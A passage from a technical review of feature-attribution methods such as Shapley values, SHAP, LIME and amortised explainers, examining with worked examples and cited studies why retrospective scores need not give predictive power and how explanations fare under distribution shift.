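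To get training data for the second task, Levy and colleagues ran the model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each version with one part missing. Training took less than 24 hours on four high-end chips. They compared the forecaster with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning and made the same predictions without special training. They also used an attention-based attribution, which scores each part of the prompt by how much attention the final answer pays to it. The figures are rank correlations between predicted and actual effects of removal on the Qwen3.5-2B model:

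| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Behaviour forecaster | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.417 |
| Attention attribution | 0.016 |

On a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the forecaster reached a correlation of 0.723 for the effects of removal, and attention reached 0.160. Levy and colleagues infer that the written reasoning contains information that ordinary reading misses. Their results support this for predicting repeated answers, where hiding the reasoning from the forecaster lowered its correlation from 0.568 to 0.316. But the forecaster predicted the effects of removal almost as well from the prompt and answer alone, with a correlation of 0.714.

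A network trained to predict a model from its past behaviour sets a higher standard than a control without explanations. An observer who predicts better with an attribution than without one has learned something from it, but the network might predict better still. Someone who needs only predictions would then have no reason to use the attribution. It might still be useful for finding out whether a classifier relies on snow, because the network's predictions don't come with reasons.

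However, attention is a weak baseline, and the study didn't test Shapley values. The forecaster's second task, estimating the effect of removing each part of the prompt, is also close to attribution itself. Removing each part and rerunning the model many times would measure these effects almost exactly, but would take much more computation per prompt. The forecaster is trained to approximate that result in one pass, much as an amortised explainer approximates Shapley values. A fair comparison with an attribution method would therefore have to count the model runs each one uses, including those that produced the forecaster's training data.

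## Why a high inclusion or exclusion score need not bring predictive power

In Pruthi and colleagues' film-review experiment, LIME had the best retrospective scores but didn't help the main student network predict its teacher's outputs. LIME only approximates the model, but even exact Shapley values with the best possible inclusion and exclusion areas can leave an observer unable to predict the model's next output.

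### Different models can share an explanation

The functions f = 3x₁ + 2x₂x₃ and g = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ have the same Shapley values, (3, 1, 1), at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, but at (1, 1, 0) f outputs 3 and g outputs 4. Retrospective scores don't reveal this difference, because the Shapley ranking, which puts x₁ first, already has the best possible inclusion and exclusion areas for f.

The inclusion test has already run the model at (1, 1, 0), the copy of the input with x₃ hidden. The inclusion curve is 0, 3, 3, 5 for f and 0, 3, 4, 5 for g, so anyone who saw the curve could tell the two models apart. But the observer in a prospective test is given the attributions without the curve.

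Very many models have the same explanation. With three features that are either 0 or 1, a model has eight outputs. The baseline output and the three attributions give only four equations, so four of the eight outputs can vary freely. For example, adding 100 to the outputs of f at (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) doesn't change its Shapley values at (1, 1, 1). The change is symmetric in the three features and leaves the total at 5, so each feature's share of the change is zero. With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 outputs and 21 equations.

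One reply is that nobody would train such a strange model, and that adding up the attributions usually works well enough. It does work fairly well for f. The prediction for each of the eight inputs is the sum of the attributions of the features that equal 1:

| x₂ and x₃ | Outputs of f for x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 | Predictions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 | 0 |
| Only one is 1 (two cases) | 0 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
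| Both 1 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 | 0 |

The squared errors add up to 4 and the outputs' squared distances from their average add up to 24, so R² is 1 − 4/24 = 0.83. Subtracting 0.5 from every prediction raises R² to 0.92, which is the additive share of f's variance. The remaining 0.08 comes from the interaction between x₂ and x₃.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses a case in which every one of d features gets f(x)/d, whatever its own value. One example, under marginal sampling, is a product of independent features that each average zero, a model whose additive share is zero. The average output stays at zero until the last feature is added, so that feature gets all the credit, and each feature comes last equally often. At (10, 0.1, 1) the product is 1 and each feature gets 1/3. Removing any feature sends the output to zero, so the exclusion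 area is only 0.17, but a random ranking gets the same score.

The better reply is to include interactions in the explanation. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses an example close to the running one, x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where each feature averages zero. All three attributions are equal, although changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of changing x₁. The paper proposes giving x₂ and x₃ one joint attribution. Faith-SHAP, which *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) adapts for fast computation, can give attributions to pairs as well as to single features. For f it would give 3 to x₁ and 2 to the pair x₂ and x₃, while for g it would give nothing to any pair. An observer could then correctly predict 3 for f and 4 for g at (1, 1, 0).

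Including interactions makes explanations longer and harder to compute. An image divided into 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and pairs can't capture interactions among three or more patches. A Shapley residual measures how far a model departs from a sum of separate contributions, but *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) approximates pairwise interactions instead because it considers the exact residual impractical to compute for language models.

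Enouen and Liu suggest checking whether interactions matter on a given dataset by training an additive model and comparing its accuracy with that of the model to be explained. On hourly bicycle-hire data, an additive model had a normalised squared error of 17.4%, compared with 6.6% for a neural network and 6.2% for a model with a few interactions. Much of the difference comes from the hour of the day, which affects demand differently on workdays and weekends. On photographs of 200 bird species, a standard image network was 65.0% accurate, compared with 33.2% for a network that added up separate contributions from single patches. Allowing interactions within blocks of three by three patches raised the latter's accuracy only to 46.8%.

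Enouen and Liu take the gap as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies the image network. The gap is suggestive, but they acknowledge that another additive design might do better. Accuracy on the true labels also isn't the same as agreement with the network.

### A comparison with a baseline is not a slope

A Shapley value compares a feature's current value with its baseline. It doesn't measure how the output changes as the feature moves beyond its current value. For example, the one-feature models 3x₁ and 3x₁² both output 3 at x₁ = 1 and 0 at the baseline of zero, so x₁ gets an attribution of 3 in each. Inclusion and exclusion tests with this baseline only set x₁ to 1 or 0, where the models agree, so both models get the same score even though their outputs at x₁ = 2 are 6 and 12.

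Models that give a feature the same attribution can even respond in opposite directions when that feature increases. Like 3x₁, the model 9x₁ − 6x₁² gives x₁ an attribution of 3 at x₁ = 1. But if x₁ rises to 1.1, the output of 3x₁ rises to 3.3, while the output of 9x₁ − 6x₁² falls to 2.64. A loan applicant who reads the positive attribution as advice to increase x₁ would be better off under 3x₁ but worse off under 9x₁ − 6x₁².

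Enouen and Liu reply that this misreads the Shapley value, which gives a curve's height at one point, not its slope. In their example, f = cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/4 the attribution of x₁ is zero, although the model depends on x₁. Someone who wants to know how x₁ affects the output should compute attributions at many values of x₁ and plot them. The plot would distinguish 3x₁ from 3x₁². Selbæk and Hammer's fixed rule uses attributions this way.

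Such a curve is less useful when the attribution also depends on other features. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) plots the SHAP value of age for one patient and for the 50 most similar patients. Among patients of nearly the same age, some values are positive and others negative, so age alone doesn't determine even the sign. SHAP values become informative where they are stable across a neighbourhood, but the plot can still mislead if the model isn't additive.

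The running example has the same problem. With a zero baseline, the attribution of x₂ at x₂ = 1 is 1 if x₃ = 1 and 0 if x₃ = 0. The curve shows the average, 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. Adding up curves built from the explanations of all eight inputs gives an R² of 0.875, lower than the 0.92 from one explanation and a constant shift. With marginal sampling instead of the zero baseline, the curves also reach 0.92.

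### When one feature copies another

Suppose x₁ is a coin flip, 0 or 1, and x₂ always equals x₁. The model is f = 4x₁, which does not depend on x₂. At (1, 1) the output is 4, and the average output is 2.

| Known features | Value with marginal sampling | Value with conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ | 4 | 4 |
| x₂ | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley values | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

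Conditional sampling splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂ because either feature reveals the other. In an inclusion test that uses a conditional evaluation model, such as the one in the FastSHAP image experiments, revealing x₂ alone restores the whole output, so ranking x₂ first scores as well as ranking x₁ first, consistent with the equal split. But changing only x₂, which moves the input from (1, 1) to (1, 0), leaves the output unchanged, while an observer who subtracts the attribution of x₂ would predict an output of 3.

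The conditional values are still useful for some predictions. As long as x₂ keeps copying x₁, an observer who has learned that high x₂ goes with high outputs will be right every time. The prediction fails if someone changes x₂ without changing x₁, or if x₂ stops copying x₁ for some other reason.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued for years about whether to use marginal or conditional values, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither is right in general. In their terms, marginal sampling is true to the model and conditional sampling is true to the data.

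One study trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was in the data, but the model didn't use it. Marginal Shapley values gave it no credit, while conditional values gave it some because it correlates with features the model used. Crediting body mass index would be a mistake in an account of the model's formula, but it could help an auditor find out whether a model that excludes a sensitive attribute, such as race, relies on it indirectly through other features.

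Chen and colleagues then gave one example in favour of each approach. For marginal Shapley values, they used a model that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

This result was guaranteed because the procedure is an exclusion test with a baseline of averages, and the model is linear in the output being measured, the log odds of default. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the output falls when the feature is set to the average. Therefore, no ranking could have beaten the marginal one in this test. The example illustrates well what marginal values are for, but it isn't independent evidence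 that they are better.

Chen and colleagues tested conditional values on gene measurements from patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model that tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. The biologist here cares about the genes rather than this particular model, which may have kept the wrong gene from a group. Using marginal values with a different linear model, one that spreads weight across correlated genes, worked about as well. This took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

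Both approaches have other drawbacks. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive.

Marginal Shapley values can be uninformative about a model's outputs on real inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a case where x₂ always equals x₁ and the model is constant within each cell of a grid. The values depend partly on the model's outputs for combinations of x₁ and x₂ that never occur, and those outputs can be anything. Someone who already knows the model's output for one input therefore learns nothing more from the Shapley values about its outputs on other real inputs.

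That is consistent with the earlier example in which SHAP curves predicted x₁x₂ perfectly when x₂ copied x₁. Dividing each output equally between the features gave the same curves in that example, so all the information came from the outputs.

A compromise is to report how much of the credit comes from the model and how much from dependence between features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each conditional value in this way. For the model x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with standard normal features whose correlation is 0.8, each feature gets a value of 1, of which 0.4 comes from dependence. This split is more useful for prediction than either value alone, because an observer can tell how much of the credit comes from the correlation.

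### Importance and direction

An attribution can correctly show that a feature matters without showing which way the output will move when the feature changes. For the model 3x₁ with an average x₁ of 0.5, the marginal attribution at x₁ = 0.2 is −0.9 because x₁ is below average, even though raising x₁ raises the output. Retrospective tests that plot only the size of the change, like the sales-forecasting test, don't check direction.

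Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured importance and direction separately inside a language model, GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features. They then used SHAP to explain these classifiers, which are called probes.

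Xie and Al-Moubayed tested the attributions by increasing each of 116 features in turn and measuring the change in GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The table gives rank correlations between these changes and each feature's average attribution over 2,000 sentences. They ignored the signs when measuring importance and kept them when measuring direction.

| Score | Importance | Direction |
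|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, neural-network probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP gave a modest indication of which features mattered but did not reliably indicate direction, while the linear probe's plain weights did the reverse. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that importance and direction need separate tests.

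Averaging probably explains much of the poor result for direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its average value in the 2,000 test sentences and its average value in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random draws from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of that difference are mostly due to chance. Dividing each attribution by the feature's difference from the background average would recover the weight, which did predict direction.

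Attributions for individual sentences predicted the direction of a feature's effect somewhat better than averaged attributions did. Among features active in a sentence, the sentence-level attributions' correlation with the signed effect of switching the feature off was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged attributions. The averaged attributions did better on importance with the neural-network probe, at 0.371 against 0.077.

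Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the affected features from others with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one sentiment word from a sentence, the score was 0.520. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may also contribute. Most features are usually zero, so a feature that the deletion switched off hardly differs from its background average and gets little attribution.

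These results are weaker evidence about SHAP than they look, because SHAP explained the probes while the test measured GPT-2's own word preferences. The probes classified only about three-quarters of the sentences correctly, and even a perfect explanation of a probe could predict GPT-2's preferences badly. The study also covers one small model, one layer and one task.

### The impossibility theorems

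The pairs of models above show that particular explanations can fail. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The theorems need three main assumptions:

- The method is complete, which is another name for having the efficiency property.
- The method is linear, meaning that adding two models together adds their attributions.
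- The set of possible models is moderately rich. Roughly, for any behaviour close to the input, it includes models that behave that way there and differ further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

The theorems concern yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour near the input. One is whether raising a feature slightly gives a higher output than lowering it, which matters to someone who wants to reverse a decision. Another is whether the feature has any effect nearby.

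The models 3x₁ and 9x₁ − 6x₁² show why attributions can't settle such questions. Both have an attribution of 3 at x₁ = 1, but a small increase in x₁ raises the output of only the first. Suppose an observer who sees this attribution answers "the output will rise" with probability q. The observer is then right about the first model with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q. More generally, let sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models for which the answer is yes, and specificity the lowest among models for which it is no. Then

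sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

If an observer ignores the attribution and guesses by flipping a biased coin, the observer's rates of being right about the two models add up to exactly 1, whatever the bias. This is what "no better than guessing" means in the theorems. An observer who is right 90% of the time about the first model can be right only 10% of the time about the second.

The inequality is about the worst pair of models in the class, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is useless for a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result. In their experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing at such questions. They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

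### Restricted models and extra queries

The theorems do not apply if the observer knows that the model is simple enough. For example, if the model is linear, dividing each feature's marginal Shapley value by the feature's distance from its average gives that feature's slope exactly. With all the slopes and one output, the observer can predict the model's output for any input.

Günther and colleagues study how simple a model must be for its explanations to be informative. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some model behaviour that the prediction alone doesn't. Marginal Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. The reason also helps explain the gap between retrospective and prospective tests. The Shapley values at x depend only on the model's average output and its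 outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. When features are continuous, a new input almost never shares an exact value with x, so a deep enough tree can output anything on the new inputs without changing the explanation of x. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, which limits what it can output on the new inputs.

The masked copies in an inclusion or exclusion test also share feature values with x, except for the copy with every feature hidden. So these tests evaluate the model almost entirely on the thin set of points that determines the Shapley values, while a prospective test evaluates it at other points.

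Günther and colleagues prove that if SHAP is uninformative for one input in an unrestricted class, it remains uninformative after any finite number of explanations. But their definition counts only behaviour that the observer can rule out with certainty, and they leave open whether many explanations could make some models very improbable. Real models are probably much less extreme than the worst trees in the proof, since Selbæk and Hammer's SHAP curves recovered about 80% of the variance on ordinary tabular data.

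Extra runs of the model do help if its output can't change too fast. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that their result does not apply to direct queries in that case. Suppose the output changes by at most 10 for each unit of x₁. Running the model at 51 evenly spaced values of x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 puts every value in that range within 0.01 of a query, so the observer knows every output to within 0.1. By comparison, KernelSHAP can need thousands of runs for one explanation. But direct queries require many more runs when several features change together. The same spacing for three features needs 132,651 runs.

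Enouen and Liu object that SHAP values computed at several values of the feature make all the theorems' questions easy to answer. They are right, but the attributions at each of those inputs add up to the model's output minus a constant, so these explanations contain direct queries to the model, and running the model alone would have taken less computation. Their more important objection is that the theorems' questions change one feature at a time and so don't test interactions, which Enouen and Liu consider SHAP's real limitation.

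### Estimation error is a separate problem

All these limits apply to exact Shapley values, and training an amortised explainer better cannot reduce them. Günther and colleagues write that if an exact explanation contains no information, "neither does its estimate". Better training can only reduce the errors that the explainer itself adds.

In the running example, suppose a network estimates the attributions as (2.7, 1.2, 1.1) instead of (3, 1, 1). Adding up the attributions over the eight inputs then gives an R² of 0.82 instead of 0.83. The estimation error lowers R² by about 0.01, while the exact attributions already fall 0.17 short of a perfect score. A less accurate estimate can even predict better than the exact attributions. The attributions (3, 0.5, 0.5) don't add up to the output of 5, but they give an R² of 0.875 because they overshoot less when only one of x₂ and x₃ equals 1.

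Estimating Shapley values more accurately therefore solves only part of the problem. In Enouen and Liu's experiments on artificial data with ten features, their additive explainer learned the Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP. But even OperatorSHAP's nearly exact values for shallow water explained little more than half the variation across masked copies of the input.

Researchers can separate the two effects by running the same prospective test twice, once with the amortised attributions and once with attributions from a slow estimator run to convergence. The difference between the scores is the effect of estimation error. The prediction errors that remain with the converged attributions come from the Shapley values themselves and from the rule or person using them to predict.

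## New inputs from a different distribution

A prospective score depends on which new inputs the scorer chooses, even when the model and the explanation stay the same. Take f = 3x₁ + 2x₂x₃ again, with the attributions (3, 1, 1) and the rule that predicts an output by adding up the attributions of the features that equal 1. When all three features are independent coin flips, R² is 0.83. If x₂ equals x₃ in every new input, every prediction is correct and R² is 1. If exactly one of x₂ and x₃ equals 1 in every new input, every prediction is too high by 1 and R² falls to 0.56.

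Researchers mostly test explanations on near copies of the explained input, new draws from the same source, or data from another place or time. The right choice depends on what the explanation is for. A loan applicant who wants to know what a higher income would change needs predictions about near copies of the application, while a bank that will use the model next year needs predictions about next year's applicants.

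*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves that no explanation that simplifies a model stays faithful under every distribution. Suppose an explanation does well on the original data but makes an average extra error of δ on some group of inputs. If a share λ of the new data comes only from that group and the rest comes from the original source, the average extra error is at least λδ minus a small constant. In the running example, the explanation has a squared error of 1 on inputs where exactly one of x₂ and x₃ equals 1, and no error on all others. If such inputs make up 2% of the original data, the average error is 0.02. If a fifth of the new data comes only from this group, the average error rises to 0.216. The theorem proves that a harmful shift exists but doesn't show that one is likely, and a small shift adds only a small error.

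### One surrogate, several scores

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how much the score of a single explanation can vary. The explanations here are local surrogates, simple models that imitate a complicated one around a given input, as in LIME. For a surrogate g, a reference predictor r and a chosen distribution of test inputs,

skill = 1 − D(g) / D(r)

where D is the average squared difference from the explained model's output. Selbæk and Hammer's R² has the same form, with the model's average output as the reference, so a skill of 0 means no improvement on the reference.

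Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then picked 50 locations where the network's probability was close to 50%. Around each location, Burger drew 3,000 random points and fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions there. Burger then tested the regression on another 4,500 points from the same random cloud, comparing it with a baseline that always predicted the network's average output on the fitting points.

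| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.795 |
| All points | 100% | 0.054 | 0.742 |

The overall error is the average of the three regional errors, weighted by the share of points in each region. Few test points lie close to the explained point, so a surrogate can score well overall while doing badly in the area it is supposed to explain. At the explained points, the surrogate's predicted probability was off by an average of 0.19.

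The set-up probably exaggerates the contrast. The random cloud had a standard deviation as large as the radius of a crescent, so the surrogates weren't very local. A narrower cloud would probably have improved the scores near the explained points. All 50 points also lay on the decision boundary, where the network's output changes fastest.

A surrogate's error depends on the points used to fit it as well as the points used to test it. In a second experiment, Burger fitted surrogates to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 people in census data, then tested each surrogate on the 50 people in held-out data most similar to the person being explained. With LIME's usual sampling, the squared error was 0.0172. When Burger instead fitted the surrogates to resampled records of similar real people, the error was 0.0064. The two procedures differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate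 the cause of the lower error.

Shuffling each feature's values among those similar records hardly changed the error, which was 0.0066. But it changed the top-ranked feature in 20% of the explanations, compared with 8% when Burger drew a new sample of intact records. Two surrogates can therefore predict nearby outputs about equally well but rank different features first.

### Explanations from past years

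*Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) compares explanations across years of maize field trials. Each explanation consists of 16 signed numbers, one for each environmental measure, such as heat or water availability. The signs come from a regression, and the sizes come partly from a tree model's SHAP values.

They explained the average yield at each location in a given year and an interaction, meaning how strongly yield at that location varied along the main axis of genetic difference among the maize hybrids. For each quantity, they built one explanation from five years of data and another from the following year, then computed the cosine similarity between the two. The similarity is 1 when the numbers in the two explanations have the same signs and proportions, and 0 when they are unrelated.

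| Quantity explained | Median similarity, 2019–2023 | Range | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yield | 0.831 | 0.736 to 0.962 | 0.811 |
| Interaction with genetics | 0.295 | 0.006 to 0.822 | 0.271 |

For average yield, they fixed a 2024 forecast in advance, with an 80% interval from 0.755 to 0.942, and the result fell inside it. They made no numerical forecast for the interaction because its past results varied too much.

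Noisy measurement of the interaction doesn't fully account for the difference. To check the measurement's reliability, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi split the hybrids at each location in half and correlated the results from the two halves. This correlation was 0.352 in 2019, when the explanation carried over well (0.822), but 0.798 in 2020, when it didn't carry over at all (0.006). Explanations built from different resamples of the same period also agreed closely, with similarities of 0.77 to 0.95. But each year had few locations (22 in 2024) and the 16 measures are correlated, so a chance pattern among one year's locations might persist across resamples and still be absent the next year.

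Interactions don't always change this much. For grain moisture, the median similarity was 0.907 for the average and 0.859 for the interaction.

The choice of test data also affected the conclusion. When Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi divided the locations at random, ignoring the year, the similarity for the yield interaction rose from 0.295 to 0.512. For average yield it fell slightly, from 0.831 to 0.793. Someone who tested the interaction explanation only on randomly held-out data would have overestimated how well it would hold in a future year.

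This audit tests whether explanations persist, not whether they predict a model's outputs, and an explanation can do one without the other. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁, and the model is 4x₁ one year and 4x₂ the next. Both models give the same output for every real input, but with marginal sampling their attributions at (1, 1) are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which have a similarity of 0. By contrast, the attributions (3, 1, 1) and (30, 10, 10) have a similarity of 1, but someone who used the first to predict the second model's outputs would be wrong by a factor of ten.

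### Text classifiers outside their training domain

Retrospective scores also change when the inputs come from a different distribution. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT classifiers on one kind of review and tested explanations of the classifiers' predictions on other kinds. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness often improved on the other kinds, although the researchers had expected the explanations to become less faithful.

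The table shows comprehensiveness, where higher is better. DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a blank input, and scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients. SST and IMDB are collections of film reviews, and the last three rows use Amazon product reviews.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random | Attention | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
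| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Instruments | Instruments | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Instruments | Music | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Instruments | Pantry goods | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

For the Yelp classifier, DeepLift's score rose from 0.16 to 0.21 and 0.23 on film reviews, but its lead over the random ranking stayed at 0.04, so the higher scores don't mean that it explained the film reviews better. Both scores probably rose because the classifier was less stable on unfamiliar text, so removing almost any words changed its output more.

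For the classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments, random rankings beat both attention and DeepLift on reviews of the other two kinds of product. DeepLift also did worse than random on two of the six datasets when the classifier had trained on the same kind of review, so unfamiliar text wasn't the only cause of such failures. Scaled attention beat random in every comparison.

Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method on new kinds of text only if it beats a random ranking there. The random ranking has to be scored on the same inputs, because a baseline from the original domain would have made DeepLift's apparent improvement look real. In prospective tests, Burger's skill measure likewise scores the reference predictor on the same inputs as the surrogate.

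### Amortised explainers on unfamiliar inputs

An amortised explainer adds another source of error, because it may do badly on inputs unlike its training data. The proofs that such explainers can learn exact Shapley values don't cover those inputs. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) adapts FastSHAP to agents that learn by trial and error. Its proof covers only situations the agent could encounter under its current behaviour. As the agent learns, it may reach other situations, so the explainer has to keep training too.

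FastSHAP's sum correction can hide this kind of error, because the attributions still add up to the correct total even if the explainer divides it badly among the features.

Yang and colleagues used their amortised explainer, trained on Yelp, to explain the same classifier's predictions on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Its rank correlation with the reference values was about 0.50, compared with 0.61 on Yelp. The change of domain probably reduced accuracy by more than this difference suggests, because the reference values seem easier to estimate on SST-2. KernelSHAP reached 0.46 there with 100 sampled sets, but 0.24 on Yelp with 200. On SST-2, the explainer was slightly more accurate than KernelSHAP with 100 sets and about 90 times faster. Yang and colleagues still advise against relying on explanations from a new domain without checking them.

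### Selective explanations

One response is to detect when an amortised explanation is likely to be wrong and spend more computation on it. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, do this as follows:

1. Train an amortised explainer.
2. For each input, estimate how far its attributions are likely to be from the Shapley values.
3. On separate calibration data, set a threshold so that a chosen share of inputs, such as 80%, falls below it.
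4. Below the threshold, use the amortised attributions unchanged.
5. Above it, run the model on many masked copies of the input to get a second estimate, and blend the two.

There are two proposed ways to carry out step 2. The first is to train 20 explainers that differ only in their random seeds and measure how much their attributions vary for the same input. The second is to train a single extra network to predict the squared difference between the amortised attributions and a sampled estimate.

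The blend in step 5 is

λ × amortised attributions + (1 − λ) × sampled attributions

In the running example, suppose the explainer outputs (2, 2, 1) and sampling a single order of arrival gives (3, 0, 2). Each has a squared distance of 2 from the true values, (3, 1, 1). With λ = ½, the blend is (2.5, 1, 1.5), which has a squared distance of 0.5 because the two estimates err in different directions.

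In practice the true values are unknown, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues choose λ on the calibration data. They group inputs with similar estimated uncertainty and pick the λ that brings each group's blends closest to a separate sampled estimate. If they compared the blends with the same sample that went into them, the best λ would always be 0.

If the sampled estimate takes n model runs and a fraction α of inputs skip it, each explanation takes 1 + (1 − α)n runs on average, counting the explainer's own pass as one. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.8, the average is 201 runs.

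The experiments used two tabular datasets, Adult (census records) and News (online articles), and two text datasets, Yelp and Toxigen (statements that may be toxic). The first two columns of the table show how well each kind of uncertainty estimate ranked the explanations by their true error. The last column gives the error when the explainer explained only the half of the inputs with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

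| Dataset | Rank correlation, 20 explainers | Rank correlation, extra network | Squared error, all inputs | Squared error, selected half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.014 | under 0.003 |
| News | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.032 | under 0.025 |
| Yelp | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.11 | under 0.07 |
| Toxigen | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.032 | under 0.007 |

The extra network worked very well on text but poorly on News, so neither way of estimating uncertainty is best on every dataset. On News and Toxigen, the sampled estimates were less accurate than the amortised ones, so switching to them for uncertain inputs increased the average error, while blending the two reduced it. On Yelp, extra computation for 20% of the reviews lowered the error of the worst 5% of explanations by about 30%. On Toxigen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues got better results with an average of 1,000 model runs per text than sampling alone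 did with about 6,000.

These results are strong for inputs like the training data, but the training, calibration and test inputs all came from the same datasets. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method can detect errors after a change of distribution. The network that predicts errors could fail on unfamiliar inputs for the same reason as the explainer. The outputs of the 20 explainers might vary more on such inputs, which would be a useful warning, but the explainers could also all produce the same wrong answer. The threshold and λ would still be based on the old data.

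A more direct check is to run a slow estimator on a sample of the new inputs and compare its results with the amortised attributions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed about 19 hours on one graphics processor to compute reference values for 4,000 Toxigen texts. At that rate, checking 100 new texts would take about half an hour.
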